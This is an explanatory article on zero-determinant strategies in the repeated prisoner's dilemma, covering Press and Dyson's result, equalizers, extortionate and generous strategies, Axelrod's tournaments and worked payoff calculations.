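# Zero-determinant strategies and the exploitation of adaptive players

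## The repeated prisoner's dilemma and the players in it

Zero-determinant strategies are rules for playing the repeated prisoner's dilemma that let one player enforce a fixed relation between the two players' average scores, whatever her opponent does. Press and Dyson (2012) first described them in *Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, and pointed out that they could be used to exploit opponents who only adjust their play to raise their own scores. By then the game was about sixty years old, and economists, biologists and political scientists had made it their standard model of how selfish parties come to cooperate. Most of them believed that the model favoured fairness.

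### A single round

Two players, X (she) and Y (he), each choose to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. The table gives the payoffs, X's first.

| | Y cooperates | Y defects |
|---|---|---|
| **X cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **X defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Game theorists write T for the temptation to defect on a cooperator (5), R for the reward of mutual cooperation (3), P for the punishment of mutual defection (1) and S for the sucker's payoff of cooperating with a defector (0). The game is named after a story in which a prosecutor invites two prisoners to confess against each other, but the same structure also appears in ordinary trade. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma* (1997), Bill owns a blue cap and wants a red one, while Rose owns a red cap and wants a blue one. Each decides alone whether to hand over their cap. Both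 prefer a swap to no swap, but each would most like to end up with both caps.

If X cooperates, Y gets 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If X defects, Y gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Defection is therefore Y's best response to either move, meaning the choice that gives him the highest payoff given what X does. The same is true for X. A pair of choices is a Nash equilibrium if each is a best response to the other, so that neither player can gain by changing his choice alone. Mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium here, and it gives each player 1, although mutual cooperation would give each 3.

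All of this follows from the ordering T > R > P > S. Writers on the repeated game usually add a second condition, 2R > T + S, which doesn't matter in a single round. It ensures that players can't do better than mutual cooperation by taking turns exploiting each other. With these payoffs, players who take turns get 5 and 0 alternately, an average of 2.5 a round each, which is less than the 3 they would get by always cooperating.

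### What repetition changes

The first recorded experiment on the prisoner's dilemma used the repeated game. In early 1950 Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation, an American military research institute, had two colleagues play a hundred rounds. In equilibrium both players would have defected in every round, but they sometimes cooperated. John Nash, for whom the equilibrium is named, sent Flood comments on a draft of the report, distinguishing two cases that theorists still treat separately.

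In one case both players know which round is the last. Nothing can follow round 100, so it is a single-round game and both defect. Round 99 then cannot influence round 100, so both defect there too, and the argument runs all the way back to round 1. (People mostly ignore this reasoning. In long games of fixed length they behave much as they do in open-ended ones until the final few rounds, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.)

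If there is always some chance of another round, the backward argument cannot start, because no round is known to be the last. A player can now make her choice depend on what her opponent did before, so if he defects in one round, that may lower his payoff in later rounds.

The best-known rule of this kind is tit-for-tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's previous move. Suppose X plays it. If Y always cooperates, he gets 3 every round. If he always defects, he gets 5 in the first round and 1 in every later round. If he alternates, starting with a defection, he gets 5, 0, 5, 0 and so on, an average of 2.5. Steady cooperation is therefore his best response in a game that goes on indefinitely. This is still true when the game may end at any time, provided that the chance of a further round is at least two in three. Below that, he does better by defecting in the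 first round. When the condition holds, two players who both use tit-for-tat are in a Nash equilibrium, and they cooperate throughout.

The folk theorem, so called because theorists widely knew it before anyone published it, shows that many different divisions of the gains can be equilibria, including permanent mutual defection and quite unequal divisions. For example, Y might cooperate in every round while X cooperates only in every second round, with each ready to defect for ever if the other departs from this pattern. X then averages 4 and Y averages 1.5. Y has reason to resent the arrangement, but he stays because leaving would bring him only 1. Game theory alone does not determine which of these equilibria two players will reach, so one of them can try to push the other towards an equilibrium that favours him.

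### Strategies that remember one round

A strategy for the repeated game could depend on the whole history of play, but much of the theory uses memory-one strategies, which depend only on the previous round. That round had one of four outcomes: both players cooperated (cc), the player cooperated and the opponent defected (cd), the player defected and the opponent cooperated (dc), or both defected (dd). A memory-one strategy consists of the probability of cooperating after each outcome and a separate rule for the opening move.

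| Strategy | after cc | after cd | after dc | after dd |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Always defect | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tit-for-tat | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Win-stay-lose-shift | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Win-stay, lose-shift, also called Pavlov, cooperates exactly when both players made the same move in the previous round. Equivalently, the player repeats her move after a good payoff (5 or 3) and changes it after a bad one (1 or 0), which gives the strategy its name. The probabilities of cooperating can also lie between 0 and 1. For example, a player who forgives one defection in three cooperates with probability 1/3 where tit-for-tat cooperates with probability 0.

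Press and Dyson proved that if X remembers only the previous round, then for any long-memory strategy Y uses against her, some memory-one strategy would have given both players the same scores. Y therefore cannot use his longer memory to escape the limits that X's strategy sets on the scores. The equivalent memory-one strategy may differ from one X to the next, so a long memory can still help a player who meets many opponents and has to work out which kind he is facing. Adaptive Pavlov, a program that did well in a 2005 tournament, spent its first six rounds identifying its opponent's type.

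### A long-run average by hand

Let X always defect, and let Y play win-stay-lose-shift, opening with cooperation.

| Round | X's move | Y's move | X's payoff | Y's payoff | X's average so far | Y's average so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | defect | cooperate | 5 | 0 | 5.00 | 0.00 |
| 2 | defect | defect | 1 | 1 | 3.00 | 0.50 |
| 3 | defect | cooperate | 5 | 0 | 3.67 | 0.33 |
| 4 | defect | defect | 1 | 1 | 3.00 | 0.50 |
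| 5 | defect | cooperate | 5 | 0 | 3.40 | 0.40 |

In round 1 Y gets 0, which he treats as a bad result, so he shifts to defection. He then gets 1, which he also treats as bad, so he shifts back, and the two-round cycle repeats forever. The running averages converge to 3 for X and 0.5 for Y, because half of the rounds give (5, 0) and half give (1, 1). X never cooperates, yet she averages exactly what she would get from mutual cooperation. Y could double his average by defecting every time.

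The same method works for any pair of memory-one strategies. A player's average payoff is the sum of the payoffs for the four outcomes, each multiplied by the share of rounds that end in that outcome. When the strategies involve chance, these shares usually settle at values that do not depend on how the game began. Without chance, the opening can matter a great deal. Two tit-for-tat players who both start by cooperating average 3. If one of them starts by defecting, they take turns defecting and average 2.5. If both start by defecting, they never stop and average 1. But if each player occasionally plays the opposite of the intended move by mistake, the pair will in the long run spend a quarter of the rounds in each outcome, however rare the mistakes, and each player averages (5 + 3 + 1 + 0)/4 = 2.25. Tit-for-tat copes badly with mistakes, which later did some damage to its reputation.

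### Axelrod's tournaments

Tit-for-tat's reputation came from two computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran around 1980. He invited game theorists, and later also readers of hobby-computing magazines, to submit programs for the repeated game with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Each program played every other program, a copy of itself and a program that moved at random, and the highest average score won. Tit-for-tat, submitted by the psychologist Anatol Rapoport, won the first tournament, which had 14 entries. The second had 63, and the players no longer knew how long a match would last. Tit-for-tat won again, even though many of the other strategies came from people who had studied the first result and wanted to beat it.

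Tit-for-tat won without ever outscoring an opponent. Because it only copies, it never defects more often than its opponent does, so the best it can do in a match is draw. If the opponent defects in the last round, it ends 5 points behind. It came top because its matches were mostly long runs of mutual cooperation, while more aggressive programs lowered each other's scores. Axelrod credited its success to five properties. It was never the first to defect, it retaliated, it forgave, it did not try to do better than the other player, and it was simple enough for others to understand. For thirty years, the standard lesson of the repeated prisoner's dilemma was that fair and simple strategies do best and that trying to get more than an equal share backfires.

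Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, got the surviving Fortran code of all 63 strategies to run again and repeated the tournament 25,000 times. Tit-for-tat won about 63% of the repeats, and a more elaborate relative of it by Otto Borufsen, which came third in the original, won about 31%. Axelrod's result was therefore the most likely one, but far from certain. A more serious qualification is that the field strongly favored strategies that reward cooperation. The programs cooperated in 75% of their moves on average, since many entrants had designed them with tit-for-tat in mind.

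Tit-for-tat does worse against other sets of opponents. When Knight and colleagues added 209 newer strategies, the best of the original entries was Borufsen's, in 16th place, and programs developed by automated training took most of the top positions. These winners cooperated well with one another and took advantage of weaker opponents. With a 1% chance of error in each move, tit-for-tat fell behind Borufsen's program even among the original 63. In *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma strategies*, Glynatsi, Knight and Harper (2024) ran 195 strategies through thousands of tournaments and found none that did well across all the conditions.

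So the old lesson depended partly on which programs had entered. The tournaments also ranked programs by their average score against many opponents, so a program that heavily exploited one opponent gained little if it deadlocked with all the others. These rankings were therefore of little help to a player who faces a single opponent for a long time and knows something about how that opponent changes his behaviour.

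### Players who adapt and players who plan ahead

Press and Dyson divide X's opponents into two kinds. An "evolutionary", or adaptive, player moves towards whatever has raised his own score, without considering X's score, strategy or aims. A player with a "theory of mind", or forward-looking player, believes that X has a strategy of her own and can change it in response to what he does, so he chooses his actions for their effect on what she will do or learn later.

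Press and Dyson allow the adaptive player, Y, to be arbitrarily good at searching for better strategies. Even a learning program with a great deal of computing power may count as adaptive, and so may a shopkeeper who tries out prices and keeps the ones that brought in more money. But an adaptive Y does not realise that the conditions he is learning about result from the choices of another player, X.

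What Y learns therefore depends on X's strategy and on how he evaluates his own choices. Suppose that X plays tit-for-tat and that Y begins by choosing each move with a coin toss. If he credits each move with the payoff from the same round, defection will average 3 and cooperation 1.5. He will conclude that defection is better, and his payoff will gradually fall to 1 a round. If he instead tries each strategy for many rounds and compares the averages, he will find that always cooperating yields 3 and always defecting barely more than 1, so he will settle on cooperation. If X always defects, both methods lead Y to defect.

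The second Y, who compares long-run averages, is the more capable learner, and a forward-looking X can use that to her advantage. She picks a rule and keeps to it while he learns what scores best against it. If she plays tit-for-tat, he learns to cooperate, and each of them gets 3 a round. But she can set the four probabilities in her rule as she likes, and nothing in his way of learning makes him insist on equal shares. Can she find a rule that still leads him to cooperate but gives her more than 3, and how little can she leave him before he stops cooperating?

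## How one player can fix the relation between both scores

Tit-for-tat never gets ahead of its opponent and never falls more than 5 points behind, so it makes the two players' average scores equal over a long game. Press and Dyson showed that it belongs to a large family of strategies that fix a relation between the two averages. By choosing other probabilities of cooperating, X can impose a different equation on the averages, which need not be fair and which Y cannot break.

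### A proof with school algebra

Press and Dyson used matrices, but Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund (2012) gave a shorter proof in *The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games*. X's move counts as 1 if she cooperates and 0 if she defects, and p1, p2, p3 and p4 are her probabilities of cooperating after cc, cd, dc and dd, with her own move listed first. After mutual cooperation, her last move was 1 and her next move is p1 on average, so the average change is p1 − 1. If she has just defected, she starts from 0, so the average change is p3 after dc and p4 after dd.

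X now picks three numbers, α, β and γ. She sets her four probabilities so that after every outcome the change equals α times her own payoff, plus β times Y's payoff, plus γ.

| Last round | X's payoff | Y's payoff | Average change in X's cooperation | X sets this equal to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cc | 3 | 3 | p1 − 1 | 3α + 3β + γ |
| cd | 0 | 5 | p2 − 1 | 5β + γ |
| dc | 5 | 0 | p3 | 5α + γ |
| dd | 1 | 1 | p4 | α + β + γ |

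Add up the changes over n rounds. Everything in the middle cancels, and what remains is X's chance of cooperating in round n + 1 minus her chance of cooperating in round 1. Both chances lie between 0 and 1, so the total lies between −1 and 1 however long the game goes on. But the same total also equals α times the sum of X's payoffs, plus β times the sum of Y's, plus γ times n. Dividing by n shows that

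α × (X's average) + β × (Y's average) + γ

is at most 1/n away from zero. In the long run it is zero.

This argument holds whatever strategy Y uses. Y can influence how often each row of the table occurs, but the last two columns agree in every row, so the equation holds for any mixture of rows. A strategy that enforces such an equation between the scores is called a zero-determinant (ZD) strategy.

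For tit-for-tat, α = 1/5, β = −1/5 and γ = 0. The change in X's cooperation is then a fifth of the difference between the two payoffs. This is 0, −1, 1 and 0 in the four rows, which gives the cooperation probabilities 1, 0, 1 and 0. With these values, the equation makes the two players' average payoffs equal.

X has four probabilities to choose and only three free numbers behind them, so ZD strategies must meet one condition. For payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 it works out as 2(p2 + p3) = 3p1 + p4 − 1. Tit-for-tat passes, since both sides equal 2. Win-stay-lose-shift fails (0 against 3), and so do always cooperate and always defect. (One useless rule also passes: 1, 1, 0, 0, which repeats its opening move for ever. It has α, β and γ all equal to zero, so the equation reads 0 = 0.)

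The possible results can be plotted on a graph with Y's average score on one axis and X's on the other. When X uses an ordinary memory-one strategy, Y can usually reach any point in a region of this graph. According to *Expectation-enforcing strategies for repeated games* (Dimou and McAvoy, 2025), that region is a polygon with at most 11 corners. If X uses a ZD strategy instead, the region shrinks to a line segment, and Y can only choose where on it the two scores fall.

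Ichinose and Masuda (2018), in *Zero-determinant strategies in finitely repeated games*, proved that the only other memory-one strategies that force a straight line are those that ignore the past and cooperate with the same probability in every round. If X always defects, for example, each time Y cooperates instead of defecting, he lowers his own score by 1 and raises X's by 4, so X's average is always 5 minus four times Y's. Lines forced by these strategies always slope downwards, so a higher score for one player means a lower score for the other. ZD strategies can also produce lines that slope upwards, and the extortionate strategies of the next section depend on that.

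### Setting Y's score

The simplest ZD strategies have α = 0. X's payoff then drops out of the equation, which fixes Y's average payoff at −γ/β. Theorists call such a strategy an equalizer.

Suppose that X wants to cooperate with probability 0.99 after mutual cooperation and 0.01 after mutual defection. The first and last rows of the table give

3β + γ = −0.01 and β + γ = 0.01,

so β = −0.01 and γ = 0.02. The middle rows then give p2 = 1 − 0.05 + 0.02 = 0.97 and p3 = 0.02. Her full strategy is 0.99, 0.97, 0.02, 0.01, and Y's average is 0.02/0.01 = 2.

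The change in X's probability of cooperating is always 0.01 × (2 − Y's last payoff). When Y gets more than 2, X is slightly less likely to cooperate than if she repeated her last move, and when Y gets less than 2, she is slightly more likely to. Here is what happens against four opponents.

| Y's strategy | Share of rounds in which X cooperates | X's average | Y's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 0.67 | 3.67 | 2 |
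| Tit-for-tat | 0.50 | 2.00 | 2 |
| Coin toss | 0.43 | 2.36 | 2 |
| Always defect | 0.25 | 0.75 | 2 |

In the first row, Y always cooperates, so X switches from cooperation to defection with probability 0.01 per round and back with probability 0.02. She therefore cooperates in two thirds of the rounds. Y gets 3 in those rounds and 0 in the rest, an average of 2. In the tit-for-tat row, both players use ZD strategies. Y's strategy makes the two players' average scores equal, and X's strategy sets Y's average to 2, so X's average is also 2.

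X could have picked any target from 1 to 3. Y gets 3 or 5 when she cooperates and 0 or 1 when she defects. Whatever he does, cooperating therefore gives him at least the target and defecting gives him at most the target, so she can correct his score in either direction. She can't hold his score above 3, because he never gets more than 3 if he always cooperates, or below 1, because he never gets less than 1 if he always defects. In general, the range runs from P to R.

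X can't fix her own average score, however complicated her strategy. She can't average more than 1 if Y always defects, or less than 3 if he always cooperates, so no single value is possible in both cases. Press and Dyson tried it algebraically by setting β instead of α to zero. The only solution with all four probabilities between 0 and 1 was a useless strategy that repeats its opening move forever.

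Each player thus has more control over the other's score than over their own, and Press and Dyson suggested two uses for this. First, X can vary the score she sets for Y. She might raise it whenever his last 1,000 moves have some property she likes and lower it when they don't, so that a Y who is looking for higher scores drifts towards that property. She has to do this slowly, because she can only see Y's behaviour as an average over many rounds. Second, if both players know about equalizers, they can make a treaty in which each sets the other's score to 3 and threatens to lower it in response to any breach. A player who secretly defects gains nothing, since the other player controls his score.

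But a single equalizer with a fixed target doesn't steer an adaptive player. Every strategy earns him the same score, so his experience gives him no reason to cooperate more or less. To lead him towards cooperation, X needs a line on which his score rises as he cooperates more.

### A program that kept crashing

Press found these strategies by accident, as he recounted in Press and Dyson's *On "Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Contains Strategies That Dominate Any Evolutionary Opponent"* (2012), a discussion on the website Edge. He wanted to know whether there are memory-one strategies for X and Y from which each player would lose by defecting, and he wrote a program to search for them. It kept crashing, each time at a different point. He eventually noticed that all these points lay on a plane. He had written the program assuming that a player's strategy affects that player's own score, which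 isn't true on this plane.

Once X has chosen p1 and p4, the equalizer equations above determine the other two probabilities: p2 = 2p1 − p4 − 1 and p3 = (1 − p1 + 3p4)/2. The equalizers therefore lie on a plane inside the four-dimensional space of memory-one strategies.

Press showed his finding to Dyson, a physicist who said he had been "quite ignorant" about the prisoner's dilemma until Press began teaching him about it. A day later Dyson emailed him the general result, which included all the ZD strategies, but Press never got an answer to his original question.

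Equalizers were not new. *Performance of Zero-determinant Strategies in Repeated Games without Discounting* (Ueda, 2026) credits them to a 1997 article by Boerlijst, Nowak and Sigmund in the *American Mathematical Monthly*. In the Edge discussion, Nowak and Sigmund graciously acknowledged that "being close means not being there". They had known how to fix an opponent's payoff, but not that equalizers belonged to a much larger set of strategies linking the two scores.

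### Where the name comes from

The original derivation assumes that both players use memory-one strategies. The four outcomes then form a Markov chain, so the chances for the next round depend only on the last outcome. In the long run, the shares of the four outcomes settle at values that another round leaves unchanged.

That requirement is a set of linear equations for the four shares. Press and Dyson solved it with Cramer's rule, which expresses the solutions as determinants, numbers calculated from square arrays of numbers. Rearranging the result shows that the long-run average of any quantity in the game is proportional to the determinant of an array with four columns. One column contains only p1 − 1, p2 − 1, p3 and p4, the four changes in the table above, and X alone controls it. Another column depends only on Y's probabilities. The last column lists the quantity's value after each of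 the four outcomes.

A determinant is zero whenever two of its columns are identical. Let the quantity be α times X's payoff plus β times Y's payoff plus γ. If X makes her column equal to the last column, the determinant is zero, and so is the quantity's long-run average. The name "zero-determinant" comes from this step. X's four equations are the same as in the short proof.

On its own, the matrix argument doesn't cover cases where Y has a longer memory or changes his strategy so quickly that the shares never settle. Press and Dyson covered these cases with separate proofs. The short proof already covers both, because it doesn't depend on how Y chooses his moves.

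### Why a longer memory does not free Y

Press and Dyson showed that if X remembers only one round, Y gains nothing by remembering more, whether or not X uses a ZD strategy.

Suppose Y keeps a record of the last 1,000 rounds. After mutual cooperation he usually cooperates again, but he defects if the record shows more than a certain number of defections by X. Suppose he defects after one in five of the rounds in which both cooperated. X doesn't look at the record, so she cooperates with probability p1 after every one of these rounds, whether or not Y is about to defect. The next outcome is therefore cc, cd, dc or dd as often as if Y had defected at random one time in five. The same holds after each of the other three outcomes, with Y's frequency of defection after that outcome. If Y ignored his record and defected at random with these four frequencies, each outcome would make up the same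 share of rounds as before, and both scores depend only on those shares.

X can treat Y's moves as if they came from a random number generator, however carefully Y plans them. The economist Drew Fudenberg pointed out to Press that this shouldn't be too surprising. Nothing physical carries over from one round to the next, so a player has reason to consider past rounds only if the opponent does.

The proof for a fast-changing Y is similar. He may use a new strategy every round, but his average behaviour after each outcome again amounts to one fixed memory-one strategy, so X's equation still holds.

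Dimou and McAvoy proved that a longer memory would not give X more control over the relation between the scores. If she can enforce a relation with a strategy of unlimited memory, she can also enforce it with one that looks back a single round, though she may need to remember the probability with which she last chose to cooperate as well as the move that resulted. A longer memory doesn't give the other player any more influence over the relation either.

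### A limited number of rounds

The short proof also shows how quickly X's control takes effect, since the combination of averages is at most 1/n from zero after n rounds. Ueda worked this out for ZD strategies in general, without the usual assumption that the long-run averages exist. Y can prevent them from existing. Against tit-for-tat, for example, he can cooperate in rounds 2 and 3, defect in rounds 4 to 9, cooperate in rounds 10 to 27 and so on, tripling the block length each time. The running averages then never settle. Even so, the gap between the two players' expected total scores never exceeds 5 points.

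The equivalent limit for the equalizer above is 100 points, because β is only 0.01. Over 100 rounds X has almost no control, since Y's expected average could be anywhere from 1 to 3. Over 1,000 rounds that average is within 0.1 of the target, and over 10,000 rounds within 0.01. X can control Y's average much more tightly by reacting more sharply. Ueda's example of an equalizer with target 2 has the probabilities 2/3, 0, 2/3 and 1/3. Its limit is 3 points in total, so after 100 rounds Y's expected average is within 0.03 of the target.

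These limits apply to expected scores. Luck adds further error in any one match, and this error is also larger for the slow equalizer. Against a Y who always cooperates, its runs of cooperation last 100 rounds on average, so a short match may contain only part of one.

None of this changes if both players know which round is the last. X's equation holds as long as she keeps to her rule, whether or not she has a reason to. Backward induction, the argument that cooperation unravels from the final round, concerns only what players would rationally choose.

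### Matches that may end at any time

If there is a fixed chance w that another round follows, X can control expected scores exactly, as long as w is high enough and she adjusts her probabilities for it. A player's average here is the expected total divided by the expected number of rounds. Ichinose and Masuda found that equalizers exist when w is at least as large as both (T − R)/(T − P) and (P − S)/(R − S). With the usual payoffs these are 1/2 and 1/3, so the threshold is 1/2. Extortionate and generous strategies need w to be strictly above the same threshold.

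At w = 1/2 a match lasts two rounds on average, and X can still fix Y's average score. Her only equalizer at this point is to cooperate after cc, cooperate half the time after dc, and otherwise defect. Her opening move determines the score she fixes. If she opens by cooperating with probability 1/2, Y averages 2 whatever he does. If he always defects, he gets 5 or 1 with equal probability in the first round, an average of 3, and 1 in every later round. The first round makes up half of the expected length of the match, so his average is (3 + 1)/2 = 2. If he always cooperates, he gets 3 in every round when X opens with cooperation and averages 1 when she opens with defection, so his overall average is again 2.

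Below the threshold, matches end too soon for X to make up for whatever Y did in the first rounds. Dimou and McAvoy derived the exact threshold for any relation between the scores, in any two-player game with a finite number of actions. They also found that tit-for-tat, the best-known ZD strategy, is one of the most fragile, because in the prisoner's dilemma no strategy can enforce equal scores unless the game is infinite. If X plays tit-for-tat and Y always defects, he gets 5 points ahead in the first round and she never catches up. With w = 0.99 this leaves her 0.05 a round behind him, and the gap disappears only when w reaches 1.

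### Mistakes

X's rule depends on Y's last move, which she may misperceive. Hao, Rong and Zhou (2014), in *Extortion under Uncertainty*, called the performance of ZD strategies in noisy games an open problem. Ueda, Yagi and Ichinose (2025), in *Autocratic strategies in Cournot oligopoly game*, later cited three papers on ZD strategies under observation errors.

The short proof also helps explain the effect of errors. Suppose X misreads Y's move at random one time in twenty. After mutual cooperation, she then cooperates with probability 0.95p1 + 0.05p2. If she plays the equalizer from before without correcting for this, she controls Y's score only approximately. Y averages about 1.92 if he always cooperates and 2.06 if he always defects, so he has a slight reason to defect.

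If X knows how often she errs, she can correct for it. She plays 0.991, 0.969, 0.021 and 0.009 (rounded), the blends equal the original four values, and Y's expected average is again 2 in the long run. But she loses the ends of the range. To hold Y at exactly 3, she must always cooperate after mutual cooperation. If she sometimes mistakes his cooperation for defection, she can only do this by never responding to a defection. With one misreading in twenty, she can still fix his score anywhere from about 1.06 to 2.89. Extortionate strategies have a similar weakness, because they require X never to cooperate after mutual defection.

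### Games with more actions or changing payoffs

The reasoning that gave the range for equalizers also applies to other games. Dimou and McAvoy showed that, if the game goes on long enough, X can hold the average of a given quantity at zero exactly when she has two actions that bound it. Whatever Y does, one must keep the quantity at zero or above, and the other must keep it at zero or below. Either action may be a random mixture of her basic moves. A computer can quickly check whether two such actions exist, even in games with many actions.

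In the prisoner's dilemma, X can set Y's score but not her own, but this is not true of repeated games in general. Dimou and McAvoy give the example of a game in which X gets −1 or −2 from one move and +1 or +2 from the other, depending on Y. If X tosses a coin to choose her move in every round, she fixes her own expected payoff at zero.

Less is known about games whose conditions change during play. *On the existence of fair zero-determinant strategies in the periodic prisoner's dilemma* (2026) gives an exact test for whether X has a ZD strategy that ignores the current state of the environment. Such a strategy works however the environment changes. For strategies that depend on the state, the paper gives a condition that is necessary but not sufficient for one to exist.

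Ueda and colleagues studied the Cournot model of competition, in which firms choose how much to produce from a continuous range and the price falls as total output rises. No equalizers exist in this game. The paper proves this for strategies that switch between two levels of output, but the reason is general. A rival can always earn zero by producing nothing, or make a loss by producing so much that the price falls below its costs, so no strategy can hold the rival's profit at one value. A firm can fix its own profit, but only at zero or at a loss.

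A firm can still tie its profit to that of its rivals. By switching between two levels of output, it can guarantee itself the average profit of the others, much as tit-for-tat does in the prisoner's dilemma. But strategies of this kind cannot enforce a ratio above 1, so the model does not allow the sort of extortion that is possible in the prisoner's dilemma.

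## Extortion: how large a share can be demanded

To lead an adaptive Y towards cooperation, X needs a rule that makes their scores rise together, and she wants hers to rise faster. Press and Dyson found a family of ZD strategies that do this and called them extortionate.

### The rule and its four probabilities

A player's surplus is the amount by which their average score exceeds 1, the payoff for mutual defection. Each player can secure 1 by always defecting, so the surplus measures what they gain from dealing with the other at all. An extortionate strategy enforces the relation

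X's surplus = χ × Y's surplus,

where χ (the Greek letter chi) is the extortion factor, a number above 1. With χ = 3, X gets three points of surplus for every point that Y gets.

To enforce this, after each round X changes her cooperation, on average, by φ × (her surplus − χ × Y's surplus), where φ (phi) is a small positive number she also chooses. In the notation of the short proof, α = φ, β = −χφ and γ = (χ − 1)φ.

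| Last round | X's surplus | Y's surplus | X's probability of cooperating next |
|---|---|---|---|
| cc | 2 | 2 | p1 = 1 − 2φ(χ − 1) |
| cd | −1 | 4 | p2 = 1 − φ(4χ + 1) |
| dc | 4 | −1 | p3 = φ(χ + 4) |
| dd | 0 | 0 | p4 = 0 |

All four values lie between 0 and 1 as long as φ is no larger than 1/(4χ + 1). If χ = 1 and φ = 1/5, the result is tit-for-tat.

The last row shows why an extortioner never cooperates after mutual defection. Both surpluses are zero, so she repeats her last move, which was to defect. Y has to restart cooperation by cooperating in a round when she defects. In the first row, mutual cooperation gives both players a surplus of 2, which is too much for Y by X's standard, so she sometimes defects in the next round.

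The number φ sets how strongly X reacts. Doubling it doubles all her changes but leaves the relation between the scores the same, because φ multiplies the whole equation. If Y ignores the past, φ doesn't affect how often X cooperates in the long run. It does affect how quickly the scores settle, which is why Hilbe, Wu and colleagues call it the convergence factor in *Evolutionary performance of zero-determinant strategies in multiplayer games* (2015). By the short proof, X's expected total surplus differs from χ times Y's by at most 1/φ points, however long they play. If she opens with a defection, any difference is in her favour.

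### A factor of three

If χ = 3 and φ takes its largest allowed value, 1/13, X's strategy is (9/13, 0, 7/13, 0). She cooperates 69% of the time after mutual cooperation and 54% of the time after exploiting Y. She always defects after mutual defection or after Y exploits her.

Suppose Y cooperates with probability y in every round, whatever happened before. X can only cooperate in the next round if Y cooperated in this one, and she does so with probability 9/13 if she also cooperated and 7/13 if she didn't. Her long-run rate of cooperation x therefore satisfies

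x = (9/13)xy + (7/13)(1 − x)y, which gives x = 7y/(13 − 2y).

| Y's rate of cooperation | X's rate of cooperation | X's average | Y's average | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.29 | 2.56 | 1.52 | 4.08 |
| 1 | 0.64 | 3.73 | 1.91 | 5.64 |

X's surplus is three times Y's in every row, and no strategy earns Y more than always cooperating. The possible pairs of average scores (X's first) fill a four-sided region with corners at (1, 1), (5, 0), (3, 3) and (0, 5). X's rule restricts the pair to a line that starts at (1, 1) and rises until it meets the edge between (3, 3) and (5, 0). Every point on that edge is an average of rounds in which Y cooperated, so he can reach the top of the line only if the share of rounds in which he defects approaches zero.

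Even then the two players together earn 5.64 a round, less than the 6 they would get from mutual cooperation, because X defects in 4 of every 11 rounds and their total in those rounds is 5. Compared with mutual cooperation, X gains 0.73 a round and Y loses 1.09.

The same ratio makes X vulnerable. For every point Y gives up by cooperating less, X loses three. If Y switches from always cooperating to always defecting, Y loses 0.91 points a round and X loses 2.73. Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski (2014), in *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner’s dilemma*, had people play 60 rounds against a program with exactly this strategy, for payoffs of 50, 30, 10 and 0 cents. When a player cooperated 10% less, the player lost 1.1 cents a round and the program lost 2.9 cents, a ratio of about 2.6.

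### Why greed has a limit

X can choose any χ above 1. If Y always cooperates and X cooperates in a fraction x of rounds, Y averages 3x and X averages 5 − 2x. Substituting these scores into the extortion rule gives x = (χ + 4)/(3χ + 2), which determines both scores.

| χ | X's average | Y's average | Y's gain over always defecting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 2.00 |
| 2 | 3.50 | 2.25 | 1.25 |
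| 3 | 3.73 | 1.91 | 0.91 |
| 5 | 3.94 | 1.59 | 0.59 |
| 10 | 4.13 | 1.31 | 0.31 |
| 100 | 4.31 | 1.03 | 0.03 |

As χ grows, X's score approaches 13/3, or about 4.33, and Y's approaches 1. The last column shows Y's whole incentive to cooperate, which shrinks towards zero. Raising χ from 3 to 10 would earn X only 0.40 more per round, and only if Y still cooperated fully for a third of the previous reward. In the limit, X's strategy is an equalizer that fixes Y's score at 1, so he has no reason to cooperate. The smallest reward that still gets Y to cooperate depends on how he learns.

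With more players, X may not be able to set χ as high as it likes. In a public goods game, players pay into a common pot, which is multiplied and shared equally. *Zero-Determinant Strategies in Iterated Public Goods Game* shows that the ratio between one player's surplus and the sum of everyone else's can have an upper bound, and that this is more likely in larger groups.

Extortion also depends on the payoffs. With the usual payoffs, the two players together get at least 2 in every round, so their surpluses can't both be negative. *Outlearning extortioners* points out that extortioners don't always come out ahead when T + S is less than 2P. Suppose mutual defection gives each player 2.7 instead of 1, and X plays for χ = 3 with the largest possible φ. If Y alternates between cooperating and defecting, he averages 2.61 and X averages 2.43. Both do worse than under mutual defection, and because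 X's strategy still keeps her surplus at three times Y's, her shortfall is three times his.

### Generous strategies

X can apply the same arithmetic to the payoff for mutual cooperation. A generous ZD strategy enforces

3 − X's average = χ × (3 − Y's average),

again with χ above 1. If the players fall short of full cooperation, X bears the larger part of the loss. Stewart and Plotkin (2013), in *From extortion to generosity, evolution in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, use the same definition, except that their χ is the inverse of this one and so lies between 0 and 1.

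In *Zero-Determinant Strategies in the Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma*, Shulman (2012) calculated the probabilities for the strongest possible reactions. X always cooperates after cc and dc, but cooperates with probability (χ − 1)/(3χ + 2) after cd and twice that probability after dd. For χ = 3 this gives (1, 2/11, 1, 4/11). Here are both strategies with χ = 3, against a Y who ignores the past.

| Y's rate of cooperation | Extortionate: X | Extortionate: Y | Generous: X | Generous: Y |
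|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.69 | 2.23 |
| 0.5 | 2.56 | 1.52 | 2.06 | 2.69 |
| 1 | 3.73 | 1.91 | 3.00 | 3.00 |

Under either strategy, Y does best by always cooperating, and each point he gives up lowers X's score by three. His incentive to cooperate is also similar, since moving from full defection to full cooperation raises his score by 0.91 under extortion and 0.77 under generosity. But a generous X never scores more than Y, and if he always defects, she scores less than she would by defecting herself, whereas an extortioner never averages less than 1.

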